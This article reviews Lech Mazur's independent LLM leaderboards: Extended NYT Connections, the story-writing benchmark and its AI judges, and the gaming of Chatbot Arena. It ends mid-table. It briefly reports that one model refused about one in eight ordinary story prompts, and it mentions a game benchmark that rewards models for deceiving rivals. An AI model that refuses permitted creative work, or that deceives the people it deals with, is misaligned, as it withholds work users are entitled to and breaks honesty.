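# Reception and criticism of Lech Mazur's independent language model leaderboards

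## Who Lech Mazur is, what he publishes and who uses it

Lech Mazur is the founder and chief executive of Advameg, an Illinois company that runs free reference websites. Since 2024 he has also published his own tests of large language models (LLMs, or "models"), AI systems trained on text that answer prompts in words. For each test, or benchmark, he gives many models the same task, scores their output the same way and posts the rankings on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The tasks include solving word puzzles, writing short stories and playing games in which models make and break alliances. An independent leaderboard is a public ranking of benchmark results run by someone other than the companies that make the models.

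Mazur worked in web publishing before he produced the leaderboards. He founded Advameg in 2000, and Quantcast, a firm that measures web traffic, ranked its largest site, City-Data.com, as the 59th largest website in the United States in August 2014. Mazur's profile on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, also lists a machine learning model that predicted COVID-19 cases by county and an AI assistant for composing melodies, but no post at a university or an AI laboratory.

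Mazur posted his first benchmark in 2024, in a forum thread about the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. It used 267 puzzles from Connections, the New York Times game in which a player sorts sixteen words into four groups. By January 2025 his *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark* had 436 puzzles. Around February 2025, Mazur said he had eight benchmarks and a ninth nearly ready. He said he was "not funded by anyone" and made them "mostly out of my own curiosity", with no aim of advancing AI, making it safer or publishing papers. By spring 2026 there were at least fourteen. He announced two of the newest on the discussion site Hacker News, where he posts as zone411. One tests whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, and the other tests how easily it drops an opinion under pressure.

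Mazur thought improvement on some of his tests was undesirable. He wrote that to do better at Step Race, one of the games, models "must learn to deceive others and hold hidden intentions", and he put it among the tests where improvement would probably make AI less safe. The same group included the half of his disinformation test that rewards convincing falsehoods. He considered better puzzle-solving somewhat bad, because it meant more capable models, and better fiction probably harmless. He thought improvement was useful on tests that reward resisting disinformation, not making up facts, or not overvaluing selfishness.

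How much to trust a ranking depends a good deal on how the test is scored. Mazur can score Connections puzzles against an answer key, but stories have none, so for the writing test he relies on LLM judges, which are models that grade or compare the outputs of other models.

| Test | What the model does | What decides the score | LLM judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended NYT Connections | Sorts words into hidden groups, with one attempt per puzzle | An answer key, with part marks: one correct group of four earns 0.25 | No |
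| Creative writing | Writes a short story around ten required elements | At first a grade from 0 to 10; by April 2026, comparisons between pairs of stories | Yes, several |
| Elimination Game | Talks, forms alliances and votes rivals out | Finishing places over many games | No outside judge, though the players who vote are themselves models |
| Step Race | Talks with rivals, then secretly chooses how far to move | Finishing places over many games | No |

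Mazur's tests outside the table cover disinformation, translation into another language and back, finding the theme that a few examples share, and whether a model makes up answers to deliberately misleading questions about a document. Three more games involve haggling, trading in a market and contributing to a common pot.

### Why people want rankings from outsiders

The scores companies publish when they launch a model can be hard to compare. Mazur pointed to a GPT-4o result that OpenAI gave as 76.6% when it announced the model and as 60.3% by the time it announced a later one, o1. He did not know why it had dropped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results in a public hub, found a similar gap with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of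 55%, give or take 3 points.

Such differences can arise without cheating. Epoch AI attributes them to prompts and settings, which the people who run benchmarks often fail to report. An outsider who tests every model the same way removes that source of confusion, though the method may suit some models better than others.

Other problems can affect a test no matter who runs it. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. Epoch AI warns of this risk for MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, and makes visitors to its logs solve a CAPTCHA to keep bots from collecting the contents for training data. Saturation is the point at which top models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. MATH Level 5 was also approaching saturation, and Epoch AI added harder mathematics.

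Gaming a benchmark means raising a model's score without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outsiders have trouble catching this because most of it happens inside the companies. The 2025 Chatbot Arena affair is a useful example because outsiders were able to see it.

### How companies could game Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into a rating for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

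Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let a few companies enter many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in spring 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

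The trouble with this is partly plain arithmetic. Any measured rating contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose a company enters N versions of equal strength, with measured ratings r₁ to r_N. Each is right on average, but the highest of them is too high on average:

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r₁], for N of 2 or more.

A company that can throw away the lower scores keeps the luck, and more entries mean more luck to keep.

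Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The margin of error on each identical entry was about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. That supports the argument about chance, but it does not show how much Meta gained from having 27 entries. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality as well, and picking the best of several candidates is a normal part of making a product.

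Access to data was also unequal. Companies whose models appear on the Arena see what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. The team tested whether such data help by training a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This closely fits the definition of gaming, but it is evidence of what a company could do with the data, not that any particular company did it.

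Several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the Arena. They disclose this, and that they began investigating after noticing that the Arena showed visitors one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called the study "quite a salty paper". But when the Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought the reply missed the point, because the company has already used the hidden scores to choose what to release. He wanted a footnote beside the top model giving the number of versions its maker had tried and their scores. Cohere's stake is a good reason to check the study's counts of private versions, but it doesn't change the effect of reporting the best of several noisy scores.

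The same thing could not happen to Mazur in the same way. He tests models through the APIs (the connections by which software sends prompts to a model) that companies open to their customers, and no company has an arrangement with him under which it could enter 27 candidates and withdraw 26. In early 2025 he left out Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it had no API yet. A company could still run a copy of one of his tests on its own candidates before release, and nobody outside would know. There is no sign that any company has done so.

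### One person beside two organisations

Epoch AI launched its hub in November 2024 (Epoch AI, 2024), some months after Mazur's first puzzle scores appeared. The table compares Epoch AI's hub and Mazur's leaderboards with Chatbot Arena as it was at the time of the 2025 study.

| | Mazur | Epoch AI | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | No outside funder, by his account in early 2025 | Philanthropic grants and donations, with some commissioned work | Academic sponsors at the start |
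| Who runs the tests | Mazur | Its staff, who also bring in scores from other sources | Visitors vote; the organisers decide how often each model appears |
| What data are public | Rankings, charts and notes on method | Results to download, and full logs for most of its own tests | Votes from about two million contests, mostly without the prompts; no scores for withdrawn versions |
| How uncertainty appears | Bare scores at first; by April 2026, 95% intervals on the writing test | One standard error either side of the average, usually from 8 or 16 runs | An interval around each rating |
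| When new models appear | Once there is an API, often a few tests at a time | Leading companies' releases first, if staff can run them | Sometimes before launch, under a false name |

Epoch AI's great advantage is its logs, which let a doubtful reader open a run and see each exchange with the model and how the answer was scored. The logs for MATH Level 5 are closed because of copyright discussions, and only ten questions are open for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI also lets other researchers reuse its data freely. Someone working without funding can hardly be expected to match this, but their readers have to take more on trust.

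Publishing scores without margins of error is the more serious weakness, and the easier one to fix. In the first Connections test, Mazur used three prompts, with the words in capitals and in lower case. That guards against one odd phrasing raising or lowering a model's score, but it does less to offset chance in which puzzles are in the set. With 267 puzzles, that chance alone gives a score near 30% a standard error of almost 3 points, so the 3.7-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo in first place and Claude 3 Opus in second may not have meant much.

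Mazur has also ranked a system of his own, although people look to outsiders for rankings so that nobody grades their own work. In January 2025 his "multi-turn ensemble" placed third in his *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark*, well behind OpenAI's o1-preview. It combined existing models and had them reason in several steps. Mazur was open about the system being his, and had said that he might open it to the public if enough people were interested.

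### Where the results travel

Most mentions of the tests online come from Mazur, who posts new scores on X, LessWrong and Hacker News when a model comes out, so they aren't evidence of what others think of the results. Other people's comments tend to be brief. An early one appears on *All of Lech Mazur's Comments + Replies*, a page of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for AI safety research. Replying to the first Connections scores in 2024, Vladimir Nesov noted that they disagreed with Chatbot Arena. Claude 3 Sonnet was comfortably ahead of Mistral Large and Gemini 1.0 Pro on the Arena but behind both on Mazur's puzzles. The rankings may both have been right, since solving word puzzles and pleasing visitors are different skills. Nesov's comment is still a fair example of how readers use Mazur's scores as a second opinion.

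Searches turned up no coverage of the tests by an established news outlet, but Mazur's other business, Advameg, lists CNN and The New York Times on its company page among the media that refer to its websites.

Researchers have used his writing test more than anything else he publishes. Epoch AI keeps an archived copy of its scores in *Lech Mazur Writing*. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) examined whether word-association tests designed for people predict how creative a model's work is. They compared those tests with three measures of creative writing: "Mazur Creative Writing", the Arena's creative writing ranking, and EQ-Bench, in which a model compares the answers to 32 prompts.

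They also checked how closely each measure correlates with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 for the Arena and 0.77 for EQ-Bench, but only 0.47 for Mazur's test. The lower figure may mean that his test comes closest to measuring writing itself, but a noisy test would also correlate weakly with everything, and the three figures come from different sets of models.

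In November 2026, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used the benchmark to measure whether a new training method had improved a model's writing. In the version it used, the stories are 600–800 words long and the judges answer 18 questions about each. In the August 2025 version, which Epoch AI archived, the stories are roughly 400–500 words long and the judges answer 16 questions. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, although both go by Mazur's name. Both research teams used the grades out of ten, which Mazur had dropped from his main ranking by April 2026.

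## Extended NYT Connections as a test that is hard to game

The hard part of Connections, which the New York Times launched in June 2023, is working out what links the four words in each group. The puzzles include decoys, which are words that seem to belong in more than one group. In *NYT-CONNECTIONS*, Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami (2025) give a real example in which "Normal", "Standard" and "Benchmark" look like words for the status quo, but "Normal" belongs with "Dry", "Oily" and "Combination" in a group of skin types.

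### How the trick words work

Models get one attempt at each puzzle and no worked example, while people who play on the newspaper's site get four attempts and a notice when a guess is one word away from correct. Each correct group earns a quarter of a point, and a model's score is its average over all the puzzles, expressed as a percentage. The three prompts in the original test were ordinary instructions that Mazur had not tuned for models.

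In February 2025 he changed the puzzles themselves. An invented one shows why.

| What links the group | Words |
|---|---|
| Planets | MERCURY, MARS, SATURN, VENUS |
| Metals | COPPER, TIN, LEAD, ZINC |
| Trees | ASH, ELM, OAK, BEECH |
| Words that follow "snow" | BALL, MAN, FLAKE, DROP |

MERCURY is the decoy because it is also a metal. A model that groups it with COPPER, TIN and LEAD gets two groups wrong and can score at most 0.5. A model that finds the planets, metals and trees but misses the snow connection can still get full marks by grouping the four remaining words. A model that sorts all sixteen words can't score exactly 0.75, because three correct groups always leave the fourth.

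Mazur's extended version adds as many as four trick words that fit none of the groups. Suppose they are PLACE, VIOLIN, TICKET and SOUP. The same model now has eight words left after its three groups, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. PLACE is a plausible wrong choice because it can follow "fire", as BALL and MAN can (fireplace, fireball, fireman), though no fourth word completes that group. A model that misses the "snow" connection will now usually score 0.75.

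The free group in the standard puzzle mattered because a model could get it by elimination, even if it depended on a kind of link that models were weak at. *Connecting the Dots* (Samdarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) found that models were decent at grouping words by meaning but struggled with multiword expressions and with links that combine a word's form and its meaning.

### Two rounds of saturation

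Mazur made the change because the standard test was nearly saturated. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 90.7, and he expected stronger models within the year.

| When | Puzzles | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 267 standard | GPT-4 Turbo | 31.0 |
| January 2025 | 436 standard | o1 | 90.7 |
| April 2025 | 651 extended | o1-pro | 82.5 |
| Late 2025 | 759 extended | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.8 |

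o1's score dropped to 70.8 on the extended version, according to the April 2025 copy of Mazur's page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The trick words probably don't account for the whole drop, because Mazur had also added more than 200 newer puzzles and thought the earliest ones were easier. He reported that the rankings changed little.

The harder version extended the test's ability to separate the top models by less than a year. Posting as zone411, Mazur reported a score of 94.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in spring 2026, a little below Gemini 3 Pro. Searches found no scores for models released in autumn 2026. Any that beat Gemini 3 Pro could have done so by at most 3.2 points, a range in which the test can barely separate models.

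Models further down the table still had plenty of room to improve. In February 2026, *GLM-5 Becomes Top Open-Weights Model on Extended NYT Connections Benchmark*, a short post based on a Reddit thread, gave GLM-5 a score of 81.8 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking 78.3. It is one of the few pieces about this test by someone other than Mazur. The post treats the result as support for using such models on people's own computers for "reasoning-intensive workloads", but a word puzzle is weak evidence for that.

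### Whether a company could game it

Searches found no named commenter who accuses a company of gaming Extended Connections, and no outside check of Mazur's scores for contamination. The evidence on whether the test is hard to game therefore comes mostly from how it works and from a check that Mazur ran himself.

The answer key makes the test harder to game because a model has to name the right words to score. On a test with an LLM judge, a model might gain points by writing in a style the judge scores highly.

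Mazur added the trick words to make the puzzles harder, and they do that much better than they would stop a model from using memorized solutions. The words don't appear in the published puzzles, so the prompt never exactly matches text a model may have seen in training. But a model that has memorized a solution can still use it. If it has learned that BALL, MAN, FLAKE and DROP go together, it can ignore PLACE and VIOLIN.

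The solutions are also easy to find. Games sites publish them every day, and one example is McLaren's (2026) *NYT Connections hints and answers for Monday, November 23 (game #1261)* for TechRadar. Loredo Lopez and colleagues collected their puzzles from an online archive of answers, then released their own public dataset and promised to add 28 to 31 puzzles a month to limit leakage. New puzzles help if a tester uses them before any model has trained on them, but afterwards they have the same leakage problem as any other public set of questions and answers.

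To check whether models had learned the answers in training, Mazur scored them separately on the newest 100 of his 651 puzzles. The leading models' scores hardly changed, with o1-pro getting 81.5 on the newest puzzles and 82.5 on all of them, and o1 getting 70.2 and 70.8. The dates make the o1 result more convincing, because the model was on his leaderboard by January 16, 2025, and he last added puzzles in late March. If the newest 100 were the last to appear before that update, about two-thirds of them came out after he first tested o1. Unless OpenAI retrained the model in the meantime, it could not have learned those answers in training.

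The check is harder to interpret for other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 54.1 to 49.8, but with only 100 puzzles, chance can easily move a score near 50 by 4 or 5 points. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 18.7 to 12.0, which is harder to attribute to chance. Mazur warned that a lower score doesn't necessarily mean contamination, because the first puzzles were easier. But QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, rose from 31.4 to 34.8, so if the newest puzzles were harder, they weren't harder for every model.

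The check is also old. Connections has a new puzzle each day, so the 759th appeared on July 9, 2025. If Mazur's set of 759 ends there, a model trained on web text from after that summer could have seen every solution. By late November 2026, he could have used about 500 newer puzzles for a fresh check.

A better version would base each model's score only on puzzles published after its training data ends, and compare that score with its results on older puzzles of similar difficulty. The newspaper already rates puzzles out of five based on how hard a panel of testers found them, according to Tom's Guide's *The 10 toughest NYT Connections of 2025*. Mazur evidently sees the need to separate old puzzles from new, because he asked another tester on Hacker News whether their results included puzzles from before the training cutoff. *LLMs Play Connections*, a separate test described on OpenAI's community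 forum, uses the previous day's puzzle for the same reason.

Fresh puzzles would not stop a company from training for the format. Stony Brook University's *New York Times Connections Game Defeats the Best AI Models* (2024), a news release about the study by Samdarshi and colleagues, raises the idea of training models on synthetic puzzles. A company could make thousands of these, complete with trick words. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A model trained this way might be better at Connections, but most people read the score as a sign of something broader, such as flexible reasoning with words, which the training might not improve. Loredo Lopez and colleagues left for future work the question of whether gains on the puzzle carry over to other reasoning tasks.

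So Extended Connections is hard to game by pleasing a judge, but not especially hard to game by preparing for it.

### How much the reasoning setting matters

Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and the user can choose how much they reason. This choice can matter more than the model version. Mazur gave these scores for two OpenAI models.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
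|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 32.8 |
| Medium | 71.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra high | 88.6 | 94.0 |

GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.2 by 20.6 points at medium reasoning effort, but by only 5.4 points at extra high effort and 4.7 points without reasoning. All three comparisons are fair because each uses the same setting for both models, but any one of them is a poor guide to the others.

The reasoning setting can also reverse a ranking. Without reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.2, far ahead of GPT-5.4. With a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it rose only to 57.6, far behind GPT-5.4 at medium effort. Mazur states the setting beside each score, but quoting GPT-5.4's score of 94.0 without the setting can mislead someone who will use the model with reasoning switched off.

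These numbers are also some evidence against contamination. If GPT-5.4 had memorised the solutions, it should have been able to give many of them without reasoning, but it scored only 32.8 that way. Reasoning raised its score by 59 points, which is more like what one would expect from a model that is solving the puzzles. This doesn't rule out contamination, because reasoning might also help a model recover a half-remembered answer.

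Older models gained much less from instructions to reason. Loredo Lopez and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 to think step by step and found that a plain prompt often did better, especially on harder puzzles. The large gains came with models trained to reason.

### Whether a two-point lead means anything

GPT-5.4 scored 94.0 at extra high effort and 92.0 at medium. To judge that gap, one needs the standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary if Mazur had happened to use a different set of similar puzzles. If each puzzle simply counts as solved or failed, the standard error of a score p on n puzzles is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 759 puzzles:

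- for 94.0, √(0.94 × 0.06 / 759) is about 0.9 points
- for 92.0, √(0.92 × 0.08 / 759) is about 1.0 points
- for the gap between two independent runs, √(0.9² + 1.0²) is about 1.3 points

The 2-point gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the two settings were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Partial credit makes the standard errors smaller, but not enough to show clearly that one setting is better.

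The calculation assumes the two runs are independent, but both used the same puzzles. A puzzle that is hard at one setting is probably hard at the other too, and comparing the runs puzzle by puzzle makes use of this. Only the puzzles that one run solves and the other fails help show which run is better.

A gap of 2 points on 759 puzzles is a lead of about 15 puzzles. If the runs were unrelated, the extra high run would solve about 57 puzzles that the medium run missed, and the medium run would solve about 42 that the extra high run missed. The standard error of the lead would then be roughly √(57 + 42), or 10 puzzles, so the lead would be the same 1.5 standard errors. If the runs mostly failed on the same puzzles, those counts might instead be 25 and 10. The lead would still be 15 puzzles, but its standard error would be about √(25 + 10), or 6 puzzles, so the lead would be 2.5 standard errors.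 That would be fairly good evidence that extra effort helps.

The 25 and 10 are made up, but Mazur should be able to supply the real numbers without running any model again. His April 2025 page charts how closely the models' results correlate from puzzle to puzzle, and this comparison would need the same records.

### Other Connections tests and human players

Others besides Mazur have tested models on the puzzle. *Missed Connections* (2024), an early academic study, compared OpenAI's GPT models with a simpler method that grouped words by statistical similarity. New York University's Tandon School of Engineering reported that the language models generally did better than the simpler method but solved fewer than half the puzzles at best.

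Two later studies added human players. Samdarshi and colleagues used 438 games and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, fully solved 18%. Novices did better, and experts much better. Loredo Lopez and colleagues used 100 medium-difficulty puzzles. With one attempt and no partial credit, people solved 39% and the best model, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11%. The human figure comes from only three people, a weakness they acknowledge.

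The October 2024 version of the same model scored 25.9 on Mazur's standard test. The three figures are compatible because he gives partial credit, while the two academic figures include only complete solutions. The studies also used different puzzles.

By spring 2025 the comparison with people had changed. Mazur used the newspaper's figures for December 2024 to February 2025, which a Reddit user had analysed, and had nine models play under rules like the website's, with feedback after each guess and up to four mistakes. The average human player solved about 71% of the puzzles, with daily solve rates from 39% to 98%. DeepSeek R1 came closest to that average, and o1 won 98.9% of its games, while the best human players won all of theirs. Mazur noted that people who choose to play Connections are probably better at it than the general public. The human players also didn't face the extended version's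 trick words, and searches found no human scores for that version.

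## The story-writing benchmark and the dispute over AI judges

Mazur's writing rankings depend on the preferences of the models he uses as judges. Most published criticism of AI judges is about the method in general, and searches found none that names Mazur's judges. The fullest response to his test comes from Epoch AI, which adopted the scores and later stopped updating them.

### How the grades out of ten worked

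In the version that Epoch AI archived, each model wrote 500 stories. Every story had to include ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a core concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. The elements changed from story to story so that a model couldn't reuse the same polished piece.

Seven LLM judges then graded each story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. Six covered the writing: character, plot, atmosphere, storytelling craft, originality and cohesion. The other ten covered how well the story used each required element. Each model's score was the average of 56,000 grades (500 stories × 7 judges × 16 questions).

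The balance of the questions matters more than a few odd grades, which have little effect among so many. If all 16 questions count equally, the required elements make up 62.5% of the score. A dull story that gets 5 on each writing question and 9 on each element would average 7.5, while a much better story that gets 8 for the writing but only 6 for the elements would average 6.75.

This is the strongest reason to think the old scores rewarded meeting the brief over literary quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a later rubric with eight questions on the writing, including whether the story leaves a lasting impression and how polished the prose is. If every question counts equally, the required elements' share of the score falls only to 56%.

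The reply is that the test was built to measure how well models write to a brief. *Rubric Curriculum RL* calls this skill "constrained creativity", and Epoch AI thought the test captured literary quality as well as obedience to the constraints. People who ask a model for a story usually have requirements. But the average score doesn't show which model writes the best prose, because most of the questions behind it are about something else.

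### From grades to comparisons

By April 2026 Mazur ranked models by pairwise comparison instead. The method has five steps:

1. Two models write stories for the same ten elements, so neither gets an easier brief.
2. An LLM judge reads both and gives a signed margin. A positive number means that story A is better, a negative number means that story B is, and a larger number means a bigger difference.
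3. Mazur corrects for position, because LLM judges can favour a story for where it appears in the prompt. If story A gets 0.3 too much on average, he takes 0.3 off.
4. He combines the margins into a single rating for each model.
5. He repeats the calculation many times with random redraws of the stories and judges. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval for each rating.

The fourth step follows the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in the 1920s worked out how to place things on a scale from comparisons between them. In the textbook version, the quality of each model's stories varies around that model's rating, and the chance that a story by model A beats one by model B is

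P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / s),

where a and b are the two ratings, s is the amount of variation in the difference between two stories, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. Mazur's version also uses how large the margins are.

The judges no longer average a fixed set of grades, and they are instructed to make observations both within and beyond the rubric. This makes it easier for literary quality to decide a close contest, although the judges still compare the stories as answers to the same brief.

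The April 2026 ranking had 23 models. These are the top six and Google's best-placed Gemini model:

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Bradley-Terry rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.4, extra high effort | 4.04 | 3.79 to 4.35 | 6.11 |
| 2 | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 3.63 | 3.37 to 3.91 | 5.94 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.34 | 3.17 to 3.47 | 6.06 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.15 | 2.69 to 3.61 | 5.85 |
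| 5 | GPT-5.2, medium effort | 3.04 | 2.54 to 3.49 | 4.22 |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.54 | 2.33 to 2.77 | 5.42 |
| 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.71 | −0.92 to −0.47 | 0.12 |

The last column shows ratings from the Bradley-Terry model, the method Chatbot Arena uses, which Mazur keeps as a cross-check. These ratings swap second and third place, and also fifth and sixth, possibly because they normally depend only on which story won, not by how much, which helps a model that wins often but narrowly. The intervals for second and third place overlap, so it isn't clear which model deserves second.

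Mazur has a good reason to prefer his main method, which uses margins. Two models lower in the ranking, Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, have identical Bradley-Terry ratings of −14.98, far below everything else. That usually happens when a model has no wins, because the calculation keeps lowering its rating until the software stops. Using margins avoids this problem because a narrow loss lowers a rating less than a heavy one.

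Mazur also had direct comparisons for only 134 of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 models. The ranking method infers the rest from results against shared opponents, much as chess ratings do. He planned to focus new comparisons on pairs near the top whose order was still uncertain.

Mazur noted beneath the table that Claude Opus 4.7, in third place, refused 53 of its 400 prompts and was rated only on the 347 stories it finished. He estimated that it had an 86.5% chance of beating the rest of the pool. If every refusal counted as a loss, that would fall to about 75% (0.865 × 347/400), and the model would drop to sixth. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring writing quality, but someone choosing a model to write stories would want to know that it declined about one request in eight.

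### Whether judges favour their own kind

Many of the ranked models come from companies whose models could also serve as judges. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) cites earlier research in which LLM judges were biased towards their own writing. A judge might also favour other models from the same company, which tend to write in a similar style.

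Using several judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias toward its own company's model. If one of seven judges gave that model an extra point on every question, the model's average would rise by only 0.14 points. That could still change the ranking of models with close scores, and the increase would double if two judges from the same company did this.

The 2026 results are slightly reassuring, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came 15th even though Mazur's judges included Gemini models. Having judges from the same family was not enough to put the model at the top, though it might have finished even lower without them. Recalculating each model's rating without its own company's judges would show more directly whether they affected its place.

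Mazur redraws the judges at random, which shows how much a rating depends on which judges took part but can't reveal a preference they all share. If every judge scores ornate prose higher, every redraw will favour it, and the intervals will look just as narrow.

### Whether human readers would agree

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLM judges agree with people about fiction. They paired human-written stories that answered the same prompt on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as better. To make the votes a fairer guide, they used only pairs with a clear gap in upvotes and in which the more popular story was newer, so that it hadn't won merely by being online longer. They also balanced the pairs by length.

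On 2,480 such pairs, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time. Smaller open models scored 56–60%, and guessing would give 50%. Models that the team trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

Whether 73% is good enough depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If seven judges were each right 73% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of them would be right about 91% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of stories would reduce the error further. But if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more judges helps much less.

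Reddit votes aren't a perfect standard either. Fein and colleagues used one of their trained judges to pick the best and worst of 64 AI stories for each of 40 prompts. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they preferred the story the judge had ranked best only 56.4% of the time. This suggests that judges that predict votes on human stories well may not do as well with AI stories, the only kind in Mazur's ranking. Newer judges may do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these figures can't show by how much.

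Ismayilzada and colleagues found a larger disagreement, and it depended on which people did the judging. They asked 60 people and 60 models for stories of about five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience acted as experts. Another 96 people without that background rated some of the stories, and so did three LLM judges. The average creativity ratings, out of 5, were:

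| Who judged | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The LLM judges agreed closely with one another but reached the opposite conclusion from the experts, a problem that a larger panel of judges can't fix. The LLM judges gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words and lower ratings to stories that differed from the rest, which the experts rated more highly.

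This may not apply directly to Mazur's ranking. There were only two experts, and they correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered their marks even though nobody told them who the author was. Also, a judge that overrates all AI stories equally would still rank the models correctly.

The judges' apparent preference for varied vocabulary is more worrying because it could change the models' ranking. But the models' stories had a more varied vocabulary than the people's and were more alike, so the study can't easily show whether the judges favored the vocabulary or AI stories in general. Separating the two would require a comparison among AI stories alone.

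Surge AI made that kind of comparison with Hemingway-bench. Professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between two models' answers. Surge AI mainly criticized EQ-Bench, reporting that EQ-Bench's AI grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. In one example, the grader preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, but several experts all chose the plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash.

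Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI judges fail. It also chose which examples to publish, and "as little as 43%" is presumably the worst result rather than a typical one. The company criticizes EQ-Bench and LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) but does not name Mazur's test. Fein and colleagues also name EQ-Bench, along with WritingBench, when they say that existing benchmarks are based on the assumption that AI judges are reliable.

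Still, the two rankings differ. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places on Hemingway-bench, while its experts found that GPT-5.2, used through the API, struggled with more creative tasks. Mazur's judges put GPT-5.2 fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 15th. This makes it doubtful that skilled readers would put Mazur's models in the same order, but it doesn't prove either ranking wrong, because the Gemini versions are not the same and Hemingway-bench includes emails and business documents.

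To test this without replacing his judges, he could have skilled readers compare, say, 200 of the story pairs that the LLM judges have already compared. If the readers and the LLM judges agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish useful agreement from guessing.

### Good stories that are all alike

Another objection would apply even if the judges rated quality accurately. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that tests which score one piece of fiction at a time contribute to repetitive writing, because they don't penalise a model for reusing themes and phrases, and they give companies a single number to optimise. Ismayilzada and colleagues found such repetition in the models' stories, where the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times.

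Mazur's required elements force some variety in subject matter, but a model could still give all 500 stories the same shape and the same kind of ending. Pairwise comparison doesn't detect this, because the judge sees only one story from each model at a time. The essay proposes measuring how much a model's writing changes when one item in a list of requirements changes. Mazur's briefs would suit this measure well, since they already contain ten items he could vary.

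### Why Epoch AI froze the scores

Epoch AI used the grades out of ten in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general model capability fitted to scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, from the results of models that took several of the same tests. The expected score follows a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

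where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and k its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 0.5. The curve runs from 0 to 1, so every benchmark must too. An average grade of 8 out of 10 fits easily as 0.8.

The new ratings don't fit because they depend on which models are in the pool. Mazur sets the average rating of all the models in the pool to zero. If three models have ratings of +2, 0 and −2 and a new one joins at +4, the average rises to +1, so every rating falls by 1.

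| Model | Before | After the new model joins |
|---|---|---|
| New model | none | +3 |
| A | +2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −1 |
| C | −2 | −3 |

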